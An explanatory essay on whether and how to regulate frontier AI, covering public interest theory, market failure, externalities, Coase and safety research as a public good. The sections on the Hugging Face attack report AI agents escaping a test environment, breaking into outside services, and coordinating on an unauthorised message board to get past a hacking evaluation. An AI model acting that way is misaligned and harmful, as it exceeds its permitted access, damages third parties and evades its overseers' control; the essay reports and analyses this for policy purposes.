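# Why regulate frontier AI: public interest, market failure and the case for intervention

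## What regulation is and what would justify it

Regulation consists of binding rules that a public authority sets and enforces to change what firms or people do. Governments regulate the price of electricity, the testing of medicines and the wiring of houses, and many now propose to regulate artificial intelligence. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) reports that federal and state legislators in the United States have introduced hundreds of AI bills over the last few years. Since the first railway commissions, economists, lawyers and political scientists have argued over what gives a government good reason to regulate.

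Many of the disputed proposals concern frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the systems that companies build on them. A general-purpose model can draft a contract, write software and answer a question about chemistry, though nobody trained it for any one of those jobs. The model is the trained network, and a system is the model plus the software around it, such as a chat window, a search tool or permission to run code. A model is no longer at the frontier once better ones appear, but it keeps all its capabilities, both useful and harmful. A developer is a company that trains a model. Users are the people and businesses that use it, including, for example, a bank that runs its customer helpline on another company's model. The distinction matters when deciding whom a rule should apply to, because developers control things, such as the training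 data and the tests before release, that users can neither see nor change.

Scholars disagree about what counts as regulation. *Theories of Economic Regulation* (Posner, 1974) includes all taxes and subsidies along with direct controls on prices and entry. *General Theories of Regulation* (den Hertog, 1998), a survey, notes that the literature has no fixed definition and defines regulation as legal instruments that governments back with sanctions, from fines to closing a business. If regulation means binding rules, a tax counts, because payment is compulsory, but a subsidy does not. Nor does a developer's published safety policy, however detailed, unless a law lets an authority enforce it. Liability law is harder to classify. Courts change behaviour by awarding damages, but they act after the harm and one dispute at a time, so it is simplest to treat liability as part of the existing law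 that a new rule would have to improve on.

Den Hertog also reports a distinction between economic regulation, which controls prices and market entry, and social regulation, which covers pollution, safety at work, consumer protection and discrimination. This distinction affects how much of the older literature applies to AI. A duty on developers to test their models or report accidents would be social regulation. Requiring a licence to train the largest models would be both, since it would be meant to protect the public but would also limit who may compete.

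### The market as a benchmark

Any argument for overriding the choices of firms and their customers must explain what those choices achieve without intervention. Economists usually answer that markets serve people well when prices reflect all costs, buyers know what they are buying and sellers compete. Suppose MB is the benefit buyers get from one more unit, MC is the cost of making it and p is the price. Buyers keep buying until MB falls to p. Competing sellers, none of whom can move the price alone, keep producing until MC rises to p. At that point MB = p = MC, so people get every unit that is worth more to them than the resources it uses up, and no unit that is worth less.

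Suppose a firm would gain $80 a month from an AI service that costs the developer $30 a month to supply, and the price is $50. The firm ends up $30 better off and the developer $20, a total gain of $50. This gain can disappear in three ways. If the firm's use of the service does $60 of damage to strangers, the trade leaves everyone together $10 worse off, even though both parties welcome it. If the firm has misjudged the service, which is really worth only $20 to it, the firm loses $30 and the developer gains $20, again a total loss of $10. If the developer has no rivals and earns most by charging $90 to the customers who will pay it, this firm doesn't buy the service, and the $50 gain is lost.

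Each of these may be a market failure, meaning that voluntary exchange leaves people worse off in total than a feasible alternative would. This definition counts total gains and losses, not who gets them, so fairness has to be a separate ground for regulating. It is also narrower than the definition in the UK government's *The Green Book* (2026), the official guidance on appraising public policy, where market failure means that a free market cannot reach optimal efficiency. Practically every real market fails by that standard, since none meets all the conditions, but many would not count as failures when compared with what a government could actually bring about.

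Most of the argument about AI concerns four kinds of market failure. An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction, so the parties to it ignore it. A public good is something one person can use without leaving less for others, and that sellers cannot easily keep from people who do not pay, so markets supply too little of it. An information asymmetry exists when one side of a transaction knows more than the other, or a firm knows more than its regulator. Competition fails when sellers face too little rivalry, or when rivalry drives them all into something they would jointly prefer to avoid, such as cutting back on safety.

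### Public interest theory, as explanation and as justification

Public interest theory holds that regulation exists, or should exist, to serve the public, chiefly by correcting market failures. These are two claims that need quite different evidence. The first is an explanation, that governments regulate because markets have failed. The second is a justification, that governments should regulate where markets have failed, and perhaps only there. A rule may correct a real market failure even if it exists because an industry lobbied for it, and a real failure may persist for decades without any rule.

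The thinking behind the theory developed alongside American railways and utilities. Congress passed the first Interstate Commerce Act in 1887. Reformers such as John R. Commons, who brought the idea of public utility regulation to Wisconsin's governor, saw regulation as a remedy for monopoly, and economists including Harold Hotelling later worked out how such a monopoly should set prices. Supporters knew that politics interfered with the commissions' work, and when regulation disappointed them, they tried to design it better. Much of this was advice to governments. Posner, a legal scholar, and the economist George Stigler later restated it as a theory that evidence could refute.

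In Posner's version of the public interest theory, governments supply regulation because the public demands the correction of inefficient or unfair market practices. He found that the theory assumes markets are fragile and likely to work badly if left alone, and that government regulation costs virtually nothing. Anyone who grants both assumptions can defend almost any scheme by finding an imperfection in the market, since a perfect and costless remedy is bound to improve on it. The theory also predicts that regulation will cluster in highly concentrated industries and in those that impose large costs or benefits on outsiders. Posner reported that about fifteen years of research had found no such pattern. Governments were controlling airlines, trucking, taxis and stockbroking, and few people who had studied those industries seriously could see what feature of the market required it.

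A defender of the theory can reply that legislatures mean well but agencies carry out the laws badly. Posner thought the evidence of mismanagement weak, and saw no reason why an agency's staff, who also want promotion and fear humiliation, should work less diligently than a company's. Influential supporters of a law had also often wanted the results that looked like mismanagement. Railways backed the 1887 Act because price discrimination was undermining their cartels, and AT&T pressed for state regulation to eliminate its competitors. Posner conceded that these cases were not decisive, because other groups had supported the same laws. He was more sympathetic to a version of the theory in which legislatures give agencies impossible tasks, such as measuring a utility's true costs, and then become too busy to supervise them.

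Posner's most serious complaint was that no theory shows how a shared perception of the public good becomes a statute, in the way that the theory of markets shows how self-interested trades add up to an efficient result. A policy may help 51 percent of voters and harm the other 49 percent far more, and he knew of no theory or evidence to suggest that the majority would vote it down. He offered two possible mechanisms, though only in outline. Voters may feel moral constraints when they vote that they do not feel when they shop, an idea he took from Ronald Coase. Or the leaders of two entrenched parties may face so little competition that they can impose their own idea of the public interest.

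Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) had already stated the theory more briefly, as the view that regulation exists mainly to protect and benefit "the public at large" or some large part of it. Stigler called this view widely held but named nobody who held it when he introduced it. His test case was the American quota on oil imports, which by his figures cost consumers at least $5 billion a year. Its official purpose was national defence, to secure a domestic supply in case of war. Stigler pointed out that a tariff would have served that purpose more economically, because the Treasury would have kept the money. The declared purpose therefore could not explain why the rule took the form of a quota, and it is worth asking of any AI bill whether its declared purpose explains its form. Stigler's own explanation was that industries generally acquire regulation for their own benefit,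 which put capture theory, already developed by political scientists, into a more precise economic form.

Hantke-Domas (2003), in *The public interest theory of regulation*, argues that the theory Posner and Stigler attacked may not exist as such. He contends that what they described resembles the rationale for regulation in welfare economics, the branch of economics that judges which arrangements leave people better off, though he adds that the resemblance neither proves nor rules out a connection. His doubt is plausible, because welfare economics gives conditions under which intervention could help, and a person can accept all of them without predicting what Congress will do. Den Hertog, drawing on the economists Paul Joskow and Roger Noll, says a key problem with the theory is that it uses a method for evaluating regulation as an explanation of it.

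The version of public interest theory that critics refuted was also extreme. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, describe Stigler's target as the idea that regulation arises "solely" to advance the overall public interest. Hardly any explanation of political behaviour holds up if it allows for only one purpose. A later article, *Public Interest Regulation*, compares the classical theory with capture theory and a third rival, and partly rehabilitates the classical theory in a more moderate form.

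This criticism does not defeat the justification for regulation, but if regulation is neither free nor reliably effective, finding a market failure cannot settle whether to regulate. It is less clear how far the historical record counts against AI rules in particular, because Posner's and Stigler's cases came mostly from economic regulation. Den Hertog's survey finds the evidence on economic regulation fairly damning, since controls on potentially competitive industries such as air travel and freight raised prices and kept competitors out. It finds the evidence on social regulation mixed. One study he reports put costs and benefits roughly in balance, others found many rules badly aimed or too strict, and many of the benefits cannot be measured at all.

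### A test in three parts

To justify regulation on economic grounds, one therefore has to show that there is a market failure, that existing law and private arrangements leave it uncorrected, and that a feasible rule would do better than leaving things alone.

Because market failures are easy to allege, a case for regulation has to explain who loses, through what mechanism and roughly how much. The economist Sam Peltzman remarked, in a line den Hertog repeats, that an economist generally needs only ten minutes to rationalise an intervention by constructing some form of market failure. Showing that an AI system is dangerous is not enough. If the danger falls on a customer who understands it and accepts it for a lower price, the market may be working as it should. The market fails when the danger reaches people who had no say, or when the customer could not have known about it.

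Markets and courts also correct many problems without new regulation, which is why the case for a new rule has to consider existing law and private arrangements. Den Hertog gives the example of goods whose quality buyers cannot judge in advance. Sellers of good products signal quality through guarantees, brand names and heavy advertising, which counters the tendency, predicted in theory, for bad products to drive out good ones. Coase found that private suppliers had provided even lighthouses, the textbook public good. A developer of frontier AI has a reputation to lose and large customers who can bargain over contracts, and it faces courts, insurers and consumer protection law. These forces may not be enough for AI, but the benefit of a new rule should include only the harm it prevents beyond what they already prevent.

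Requiring a feasible rule to do better than the market avoids what the economist Harold Demsetz called the nirvana approach, which compares a real market with an ideal government instead of comparing two imperfect arrangements. Den Hertog lists the costs of regulation as those of making, maintaining and complying with the rule, plus the losses when firms and customers change their behaviour in response. For AI, Carvão and colleagues add that strict rules may push firms into less regulated jurisdictions or lead them to design around the rules in ways that make their systems more opaque. The economic theory of the second best also holds that when a market has several failures, correcting one may not improve the overall outcome. A rule that made AI safer by leaving a single developer in business, for example, would reduce one failure but create a monopoly.

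The last requirement applies to each rule separately. A clumsy licensing scheme may fail it while a simple duty to report accidents passes, so a decisive objection to one bill is little reason to reject the next. A rule can also pass without being perfect or removing the harm entirely.

Den Hertog describes a more sophisticated version of public interest theory, associated with Noll, that comes close to the same three requirements. It assumes that a market failure exists, that regulation is the most effective way to combat it, and that regulation ends once its costs exceed its advantages. Den Hertog treats this as an explanation of what governments do, but it still lacks a mechanism that would make them act this way. It is sound as advice, and the condition about ending regulation is a useful addition because a rule that passed the test for one generation of models may fail it for the next.

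### What governments ask before they regulate

Official guidance on both sides of the Atlantic covers much the same questions. British departments must prepare an impact assessment for new legislation, and the Green Book, whose current edition dates from February 2026, governs how they appraise regulation as well as spending. It requires a "case for change" that explains why businesses, households and charities cannot achieve the outcome themselves. Market failure is an important rationale, and the government lists the four families above plus co-ordination failure. Equity between groups or places is another rationale. Officials then compare each option with "business as usual", which includes whatever people and organisations would do to reach their own goals without the new measure. Under the guidance, officials should avoid an overly pessimistic baseline, which makes intervention look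 better than it is, and an overly optimistic one, which makes it look worse.

The European Commission's 2021 better regulation guidelines follow a similar order. Officials preparing a major proposal define the problem and its causes, ask whether the EU should act at all, and compare the options with a baseline of no new policy. The second step applies the principle of subsidiarity, under which the EU acts only where member states cannot achieve the aim well enough alone. It is a version of the test of whether existing arrangements fall short, applied to national governments instead of private firms.

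The American text is the oldest of the three and the closest to the economists' language. Under the White House's *Executive Order 12866* (1993), signed by President Clinton, federal agencies should issue only rules that the law requires, that are needed to interpret the law, or that a compelling public need makes necessary, "such as material failures of private markets". The words "such as" leave room for other needs. Each agency has to identify the problem, assess its significance, and check whether existing regulations or other laws created or contributed to it. It also has to consider alternatives to direct regulation, such as fees, tradable permits or better information for the public, and the option of not regulating. It may adopt a rule only after a reasoned determination that the benefits justify the costs.

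The 2003 version of Circular A-4, from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that reviews agencies' rules, asks agencies that have found a market failure to consider other remedies, such as antitrust enforcement and product liability suits, before they turn to federal regulation. Cordes (2026), one of eight peer reviewers of a later revision, calls the circular a durable framework that has lasted through six administrations, although its text has been less settled recently. The Biden administration issued the revision in November 2023, after an executive order that President Trump has since revoked (Economic Policy Institute, *Rescind EO 14094 Modernizing Regulatory Review*). Trump's order of 31 January 2025, *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (White House, 2025), directed OMB to restore the 2003 text. OMB followed with a memorandum on 12 February, and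 its list of memoranda, as of July 2026, shows no later one on the circular.

Clinton's order also remains in force and now covers more agencies. It originally exempted the rules of independent regulatory agencies, such as the Federal Trade Commission, from White House review. In an order published in February 2025 (Federal Register, 2025), Trump objected that these agencies could issue significant regulations without presidential review, and brought them under it. The amended version in Regulation Writers' *EO12866 amended by EO14215* keeps the phrase about failures of private markets. These requirements apply only to agencies, so Congress can pass an AI statute without asking any of these questions, and an agency that carries out such a statute is issuing a rule that the law requires.

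An American agency that satisfies the test may still be unable to act. The January 2025 order requires an agency to name at least ten existing regulations for repeal whenever it proposes a new one, and from fiscal year 2026 OMB limits the total cost each agency's new rules may add. The limit counts only costs, so it could block a rule whose benefits far exceed them. The order allows exceptions where the law requires a rule or OMB's director approves one, and it does not apply to regulations on military, national security, homeland security or foreign affairs functions. Whether a federal rule on frontier AI would face the limit may therefore depend on whether the agency can present it as a national security measure.

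## Costs and benefits that fall on outsiders

The usual reason to expect AI developers to take too little care is that part of the damage their models cause falls on people who are neither the developer nor its customers, which economists call an externality. If a developer had to pay for all the damage, it would have good reason to prevent it, and a regulator would have little to add.

The idea took its standard form in the early twentieth century, when the British economist Arthur Cecil Pigou distinguished an activity's private net product from its social net product in *The Economics of Welfare*. The private product is what the owner gains after costs, and the social product adds what everyone else gains or loses. Industrialists generally care only about the private product. Their self-interest therefore directs money to the uses that do the most good overall only when the two products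 are equal. The usual example of a difference is a factory whose smoke dirties the neighbouring houses. The owner pays for coal and labour but not for the dirt, and so makes more smoke than if the factory bore the neighbours' losses. A Pigouvian tax corrects this by charging whoever causes the harm an amount equal to the harm done to outsiders, so that they take it into account.

### How much care is efficient

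Smoke pours out every day, whereas many of the harms that people fear from AI may never happen. What a developer controls is how much care it takes to prevent them. Let x be its spending on care, P(x) the chance of a disaster, which falls as x rises, L the developer's own loss if the disaster happens, and H the loss to outsiders. A developer that looks only at its own costs chooses x to minimise x + P(x)L. The cost to everyone is x + P(x)(L + H), and the efficient level of care makes this total as small as possible. At that level the last dollar of care reduces expected losses by exactly one dollar:

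−P′(x)(L + H) = 1

Here −P′(x) is the fall in the chance of disaster that one more dollar buys. The developer stops earlier, where −P′(x)L = 1. If it would lose $1bn and outsiders would lose $99bn, it stops when another dollar would cut its own expected loss by only a dollar, although that dollar would still cut the total expected loss by $100. Efficient care leaves some risk, because eventually another dollar prevents less than a dollar of expected harm. A charge of P(x)H closes the gap between the developer's level of care and the efficient level, because it makes the developer's own cost equal to the cost to everyone.

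Suppose that a release would earn its developer $3bn and be worth $2bn to customers beyond what they pay, but has a 1% chance of doing $1,000bn of harm to outsiders. A safeguard costing $1bn would cut that chance to 0.1%, reducing expected harm from $10bn to $1bn. For simplicity, suppose also that the developer itself would lose nothing in the disaster.

| Choice | Developer's gain | Gain to everyone | Developer's gain after a charge equal to expected harm |
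|---|---|---|---|
| No release | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Release without the safeguard | $3bn | −$5bn | −$7bn |
| Release with the safeguard | $2bn | $3bn | $1bn |

Without intervention, the developer skips the safeguard because it would have to pay $1bn to protect people who are not its customers. The release satisfies everyone involved in it, but society loses $5bn in expectation. With the charge, the developer buys the safeguard and still releases the model, which is the best outcome for society as a whole.

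This conclusion holds even if the disaster would be much smaller than assumed. The safeguard cuts the chance of harm by 0.9 percentage points, so it is worth its price whenever the disaster would cost more than about $111bn, a ninth of the figure above. The design of the charge matters more. With a flat fee of $1bn on every release, the developer would be left with $1bn if it bought the safeguard and $2bn if it didn't, so it would not buy it. The charge has to fall when the risk falls, so the authority has to measure the risk, and a tax on harm works badly when the developer and the authority disagree about how large the risk is.

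A charge that correctly matches the expected harm can also stop a release that would benefit society overall. If the chance of disaster were 0.4% and no safeguard existed, the expected harm would be $4bn and society's expected net gain from the release would be $1bn. But the developer would earn $3bn and be charged $4bn, so it would cancel the release unless it could raise prices enough to cover the difference from the $2bn that its customers gain.

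### Misuse, fraud and electricity

Misuse fits Pigou's description closely. If a criminal pays $20 a month for a chatbot and uses it to cheat a pensioner out of $5,000, the subscription benefits the criminal and the developer, but the loss falls on the pensioner, who had no part in the sale. The legal scholar Noam Kolt argued in 2024 that organisations building AI do not bear the costs of diffuse harms to society, and so have little incentive to install adequate safeguards. But the external cost of a model includes only the fraud that would not have happened without it, and much fraud needs no AI. A tax on every subscription would do little good, because most subscribers cheat nobody and the tax would not reward a developer for screening out those who do.

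A September 2026 opinion article in The National, which applies Pigou's ideas to frontier AI, notes that factory smoke was mostly local and visible. An inspector could identify the chimney, measure the emissions and eventually put a price on the damage. Nobody can similarly measure the risk that a model will help a fraudster or a hacker, and the model's engineers cannot always predict what it will do. The harm is therefore harder to price, though it is still external.

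Data centres, the buildings full of computers on which AI runs, can harm outsiders in two ways. The power stations that supply them pollute, which is a standard externality where no charge covers the pollution. Data centres also need new power lines, and if a utility spreads the cost over all its customers' bills, households help pay for lines built for data centres. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a law firm's briefing, lists bills that would limit this cost-shifting. The No Harm Data Centers Act, which Representative Greg Landsman introduced in April 2026, would force data centres to pay the full cost of their energy and infrastructure demands. A Senate bill on federal permits would direct the federal energy regulator to protect ratepayers from the costs of data centres' consumption and transmission, and senators voted 73 to 25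 on 9 November to advance it.

Landsman's bill follows Pigou's principle, since whoever causes the cost would pay it. But public regulators approve the tariffs that spread the cost of the grid, so existing regulation is partly at fault, and the direct remedy is a better tariff. Rules about how developers test their models would not lower household electricity bills.

### Harms that work only through prices

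Some of the rise in electricity bills has a different cause. When data centres buy more power, its price goes up for everybody, just as phones become more expensive when AI companies buy up memory chips. People outside the deal between the chip maker and the AI company are worse off, but this is not a market failure.

Suppose that AI demand raises the price of a phone's memory from $30 to $60. A buyer who still wants the phone pays $30 more and the chip maker receives $30 more, so their combined gain is unchanged. Another buyer, who valued the memory at $40, gives up, and the chip goes to a data centre that values it at $100. That buyer loses the $10 gain available at the old price, but the chip creates $60 more value in the data centre. Economists call such effects, which work through prices, pecuniary externalities. The AI company has to outbid the phone buyer, so it pays at least what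 the chip was worth to that buyer. The price of AI sold to a fraudster, by contrast, does not include the losses of the pensioner who is defrauded.

Lists of AI's costs often mix price effects with direct harms, as The National's does when it puts labour disruption beside fraud and cyberattacks. Job losses reach workers largely through the price of labour, so the case for acting on them rests mainly on grounds other than market failure. Price effects can also accompany real market failures. If chip makers collude, the high price results from a failure of competition. If AI companies ignore the harm they do to strangers, they will buy too many chips and push up the price. The remedy then is to charge the companies for the harm and let the market set the price of chips.

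### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI's models harmed a company that had bought nothing from it and had not agreed to any risk. OpenAI was testing agents, which are models that can act on their own by running commands and using other software, in a supposedly isolated environment with some safety restrictions reduced. The agents reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other people. A later review by the research institute METR found that roughly 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face over six days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). It also found that about 1,200 had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board while trying to work out how to get past a common hacking evaluation.

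The known damage was modest. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but no evidence of tampering with the public models the company hosts. *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (Forlini, 2026) reported that OpenAI later identified four other services its agents had breached. The breaches happened during testing, before OpenAI had released one of the two models involved, so a rule that applied only to model releases would not have covered them.

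OpenAI did bear some of the cost. It used 3 million hours of computing on specialised chips to investigate. Experts told Forlini this was worth between $4m and $15m, although it may have come from OpenAI's existing research budget. The company was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors would want to know whether they could trust it to operate responsibly. In an incident of this size, the developer may have lost as much as its victims did. The diagnosis of market failure depends on whether the prospect of such losses was enough, beforehand, to make OpenAI take efficient care.

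The incomplete evidence suggests that it had not. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Forlini that constant monitoring of agents' logs sounded like "101 of agent monitoring". After the attack, OpenAI promised stronger controls on its agents and more isolated test environments, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). That promise implies that such measures were available, but sometimes only an accident reveals the need for a precaution.

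California, which sued OpenAI in November, alleges that the attack was entirely foreseeable and that the company ignored or missed signs of its agents escaping. OpenAI told CBS News (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*) that every major AI lab has identified the same challenge. Labs may share the problem because nobody yet knows how to prevent such escapes, or because each lab bears only part of the cost. The complaint also says that OpenAI reported losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing, though IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) notes that this does not mean 80 confirmed cyberattacks. No court has ruled on the claims. The penalties the state seeks include $2,500 for each violation, which would not work as a Pigouvian charge because the amount does not vary with the harm.

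### Coase's objection

Coase (1960), in *The Problem of Social Cost*, argued that harm runs both ways. A factory may harm its neighbours, but restraining it harms its owner and customers, so the aim should be to avoid the more serious harm. He argued that economists in Pigou's tradition had misdescribed this choice by asking how to restrain the factory. Eli Dourado (2012), in *Is There a Cybersecurity Market Failure?*, a working paper for the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, gives the example of a person who gains $10 by doing $5 of harm to another. A ban would leave the two of them $5 worse off in total. Some harm to outsiders is therefore efficient, as the formula for care also implies.

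Coase also showed that the two sides may settle the matter themselves. Suppose a rancher's cattle do $80 of damage to a farmer's crops, and a fence would cost $50. If the law makes the rancher pay for damage, the rancher builds the fence. If it does not, the farmer pays the rancher something between $50 and $80 to build it. If the damage were only $30, nobody would build the fence under either law. The law determines who pays, but the fence is built only if it costs less than the damage it would prevent. Stigler named this result the Coase theorem. It holds when rights are clear and transaction costs (the costs of finding the other party, bargaining and enforcing the deal) are low enough.

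Such bargains do occur. For twenty years, economists cited beekeepers and apple growers as a textbook example of market failure, because bees pollinate orchards and orchards feed bees, apparently without payment. The economist Steven Cheung talked to the people involved and found that growers routinely paid beekeepers for pollination.

Coase's argument also makes it important to know who can prevent a harm at the lowest cost. A bank that delays suspicious transfers may stop more fraud per dollar than a developer that screens every conversation, and a website's owner may be able to patch a weakness for less than it would cost to make every model incapable of finding it. Dourado adds that a regulator may not know which party could avoid the harm at the lowest cost, and that this party has little reason to identify itself. A Pigouvian charge on developers alone could therefore lead them to spend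 money preventing harms that others could prevent for less.

Bargaining breaks down, however, when victims are many and unknown. In the $1,000bn example, the safeguard costs $1bn and spares outsiders $9bn in expected harm. If there are 100 million outsiders, each could pay $10 to avoid $90 in expected harm, a net gain of $80. But each would gain more by letting the others pay, because the safeguard protects everyone or no one. The deal is also not worth making if negotiating it costs each person more than $80 in time and fees. If the potential victims are the world's eight billion people, the net gain is $1 each. Most of them would not know which developer to approach, or that it was planning a release. Paying developers to take care would also reward anyone who announced a reckless release in the hope of being paid to cancel it.

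None of this refutes Coase, who cared as much about what happens when bargaining is costly as about the case where it is free. *The Coase Theorem* (Medema and Zerbe, 1998) says the theorem became "a centerpiece of the modern law and economics movement", but Coase did not regard it as the main point of his article.

Hugging Face was in a far better position to bargain than most victims of AI would be. It knew who had harmed it, and its chief executive, Delangue, could get press attention. He asked OpenAI to publish complete traces of what the agents had done and to commit $100m of computing power to new cybersecurity tools (Jacobs, 2026, *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack*). By 27 July, OpenAI had not agreed to either demand (Constantin, 2026, *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI*). Even a quick agreement would have come after the harm, because Hugging Face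 could not have negotiated over a test it had never heard of. An agreement could still have affected how carefully developers test agents in future.

### When an externality is not a market failure

Dourado's paper disputes the common claim that firms underinvest in computer security because part of the benefit goes to others. Dourado calls it a "colossal error" to infer a market failure from an externality alone. The paper goes further than the Coase theorem by giving several reasons that apply even when transaction costs are high.

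Firms often take on problems that their customers cannot settle among themselves. Smokers and non-smokers in a bar will not bargain with one another, but the owner loses money by choosing the wrong smoking policy. An internet provider is in the same position when some customers' infected computers slow the network for the rest. Similarly, a company that runs agents for many businesses has a reason to stop one client's agents from harming another client, because both clients pay it. It has much less reason to protect outsiders, such as a pensioner, who pay it nothing.

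Dourado suggests that the websites infected computers attack may be the ones who can protect themselves most cheaply, by moving to a large shared host. A Georgian newspaper did this in 2008 when it moved to Google's Blogger service during an attack from Russia. That advice looks less safe since July 2026, when the agents broke into Hugging Face, itself a large host. Hugging Face did detect the intrusion itself, though, and after commercial AI tools refused to process the attack code, it used an open model to review more than 17,000 of the agents' actions.

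Informal norms can also restrain people who deal with one another repeatedly. Dourado cites evidence that security staff at internet providers acted on each other's complaints because they would soon need the favour returned. Large developers and hosting companies are in a similar position, and Delangue's decision to ask for openness and shared tools instead of suing resembles this kind of enforcement. But such norms protect the people who belong to the network, and almost everyone a frontier model might harm is a stranger to the company that built it. In Robert Ellickson's study of ranchers in Shasta County, California, which Dourado also uses, neighbours settled disputes over stray cattle by custom, and most of the trouble came from newcomers who did not share it.

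Dourado's most useful argument is that an externality is a market failure only if some further precaution would be worth more to everyone than it costs and the firm still declines to take it. Suppose that society benefits when everyone can read, that pupils learn to read by the sixth grade, and that some will leave school in the ninth without a subsidy. Schooling has a large external benefit, but a subsidy that keeps those pupils for another year adds nothing to it. Similarly, the companies that own power grids and banks would lose enormous sums in a major disruption, so they already have strong reasons to prevent one, and the rest of the country benefits from the precautions they take for their own sake.

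In the $1,000bn example, suppose the disaster would also destroy the AI developer, which is worth $500bn. The $1bn safeguard would then save the developer $4.5bn in expectation (0.9% of $500bn), so the developer would buy it without any law. Outsiders would still face $1bn of expected harm, but this is a market failure only if another precaution could reduce that harm for less than the reduction is worth. So the size of a possible catastrophe does not by itself prove that a developer is taking too little care. But the same developer would refuse the safeguard if it cost $6bn, even though it would spare outsiders $9bn of expected harm. A developer worth less than about $111bn would refuse it even at $1bn. The gap between private and social incentives therefore widens as the harm grows relative to the value of the company that could cause it. The gap also depends on how much the company would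 lose, and liability law partly determines that loss.

This gap already exists in ordinary software. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed computers around the world. According to a post on Schneier on Security, the blog of the security expert Bruce Schneier, such a failure costs the company a fraction of what it costs the global economy, and redundancy and caution are unprofitable in the short term. Some of the losses fell on CrowdStrike's customers, who could have negotiated better terms or kept backup systems, so only part of the difference is an externality. That part includes losses to people such as the passengers of airlines that used the software, who could do neither.

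Dourado's evidence that firms take enough care was thin. Much of it came from surveys in which executives called security a priority, and an executive can value security highly while ignoring the harm a blackout would do to strangers. Dourado argued that the evidence for a market failure was weak, without claiming to have shown that none existed, and noted that advocates of regulation offered few specific examples of worthwhile precautions firms were neglecting. It is fair to ask anyone proposing AI rules for such examples. Two candidates are monitoring agents' logs and properly isolating test environments, and the Hugging Face attack is evidence that at least one developer had done too little of them.

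Other writers on computer security make a similar demand without sharing Dourado's scepticism about regulation. Healey, Kaplan and McNeill (2025), in *Understanding Cyber Market Failures*, point out that the American government generally does legal and economic analysis before it blocks a merger, and that it still has substantial analysis to do on cybersecurity, which theory alone cannot replace. Meng (2026), in *Cognitive Debt*, models people who let AI reason for them and gradually lose the ability to check it. Each person's reliance makes a general failure more likely, weakens the public's ability to spot errors, and raises the output that competitors have to match, so the model supports a tax on AI use. The mechanism is possible, but the result depends on assumptions, such as that unchecked reasoning accumulates faster than skills decay, and the size of the tax depends on quantities that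 nobody has measured.

Dourado would put the burden of proof on those who want to intervene and require clear evidence of an actual market failure. This is reasonable for fraud or data theft, because the harms are frequent enough to count. For a 1% chance of a $1,000bn disaster, the clearest evidence would come only after the disaster had happened. Advocates of a rule can still show that a specific precaution exists, estimate what it costs, and explain why the developer's own losses are too small to justify paying for it.

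### Benefits to outsiders

Pigou's argument also applies to benefits. A company that uses a frontier model to discover a better battery will profit from it, but rivals will learn from the design and other researchers will build on it. Because the company does not collect those gains, it invests less in discovery than would be best for everyone. The corresponding remedy is a subsidy equal to the benefit to outsiders. Customers' gains from a model do not count toward that benefit, because customers are parties to the trade.

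The argument for subsidising frontier developers depends on how much of the benefit goes to others. According to the article in The National, AI will probably bring its greatest gains in science and medicine, with developers capturing much of them. Those private gains already give developers an incentive to invest. The Los Angeles Times cites a finding that California attracted $366bn in AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI. A general subsidy for training frontier models would mostly pay for work that investors are already funding, whereas support for uses with little commercial return, such as research on rare diseases, could fund work that would not otherwise happen.

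Benefits to outsiders can change whether a model should be released, but they affect the choice of safeguard only if the safeguard reduces them, for example by delaying the release or removing useful abilities. People sometimes treat these benefits as a reason to leave developers alone, since a rule that slows AI also slows its benefits. Suppose the release in the example also brings outsiders $10bn of benefits. Without the safeguard, everyone together now gains $5bn instead of losing $5bn, so releasing the model is better than withholding it. With the safeguard they gain $13bn, so it is still worth having unless it destroys more than $8bn of benefits.

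### Safety research as a public good

Published AI safety research has external benefits because it is a public good. If a researcher publishes a reliable way to detect when an agent is about to break out of its test environment, every developer can use the method without leaving less of it for the others, and nobody can easily make them pay. Safeguards have a narrower effect, since a developer that isolates its own test environment protects outsiders only from its own agents.

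In 1954 the economist Paul Samuelson worked out how much of a public good is efficient. Buyers of an ordinary good each weigh its price against their own benefit, but everyone uses the same unit of a public good, so its benefits add up. The efficient amount is the one at which the sum of what one more unit is worth to each person equals its cost:

MB₁ + MB₂ + … + MBₙ = MC

Suppose that a safety research project would cost $30m and be worth $20m to each of five developers and $100m to the public. The project is worth $200m in total, but no developer will pay $30m for a $20m benefit, and each would prefer that another fund it. If the project were worth $40m to one developer, that developer would fund it and everyone else would benefit for free. A market therefore supplies some safety research but less than it should, because developers skip projects whose total value exceeds the cost when no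 single developer would gain enough to cover it.

Some work labelled safety does not have this problem. Customers pay for models that follow instructions and do not invent facts, so developers have commercial reasons to study both. A developer can also keep a discovery secret and charge for the benefit, but this prevents others from using the method, which they could do at no extra cost. The market is least likely to supply work that mainly benefits people other than the developer, such as tests that any rival or regulator could run, or a public account of how an experiment went wrong.

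Delangue's requests to OpenAI fall into this last group. Complete traces of the July attack would let researchers anywhere study how the agents behaved, and the $100m of computing power would have gone to developers and researchers working on new defences. Hugging Face would have received only a small part of the benefit, and a victim bargaining purely for itself would have asked for cash. OpenAI had a private reason to withhold the traces, because they would probably have revealed in detail how its systems behave with their safeguards loosened. Those details might also help attackers, which would be an external cost of publication.

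Current figures for industry spending on safety research are scarce. Kolt reported in 2024 that only around 2% of papers at the leading AI conference related to safety, but that figure describes an earlier generation of AI, counts papers rather than spending, and misses companies' unpublished work. The investigation of the July attack cost $4m to $15m, but that was an emergency response. Even the $100m that Delangue asked for is less than 0.1% of the roughly $183bn of 2026 venture capital linked to Anthropic and OpenAI.

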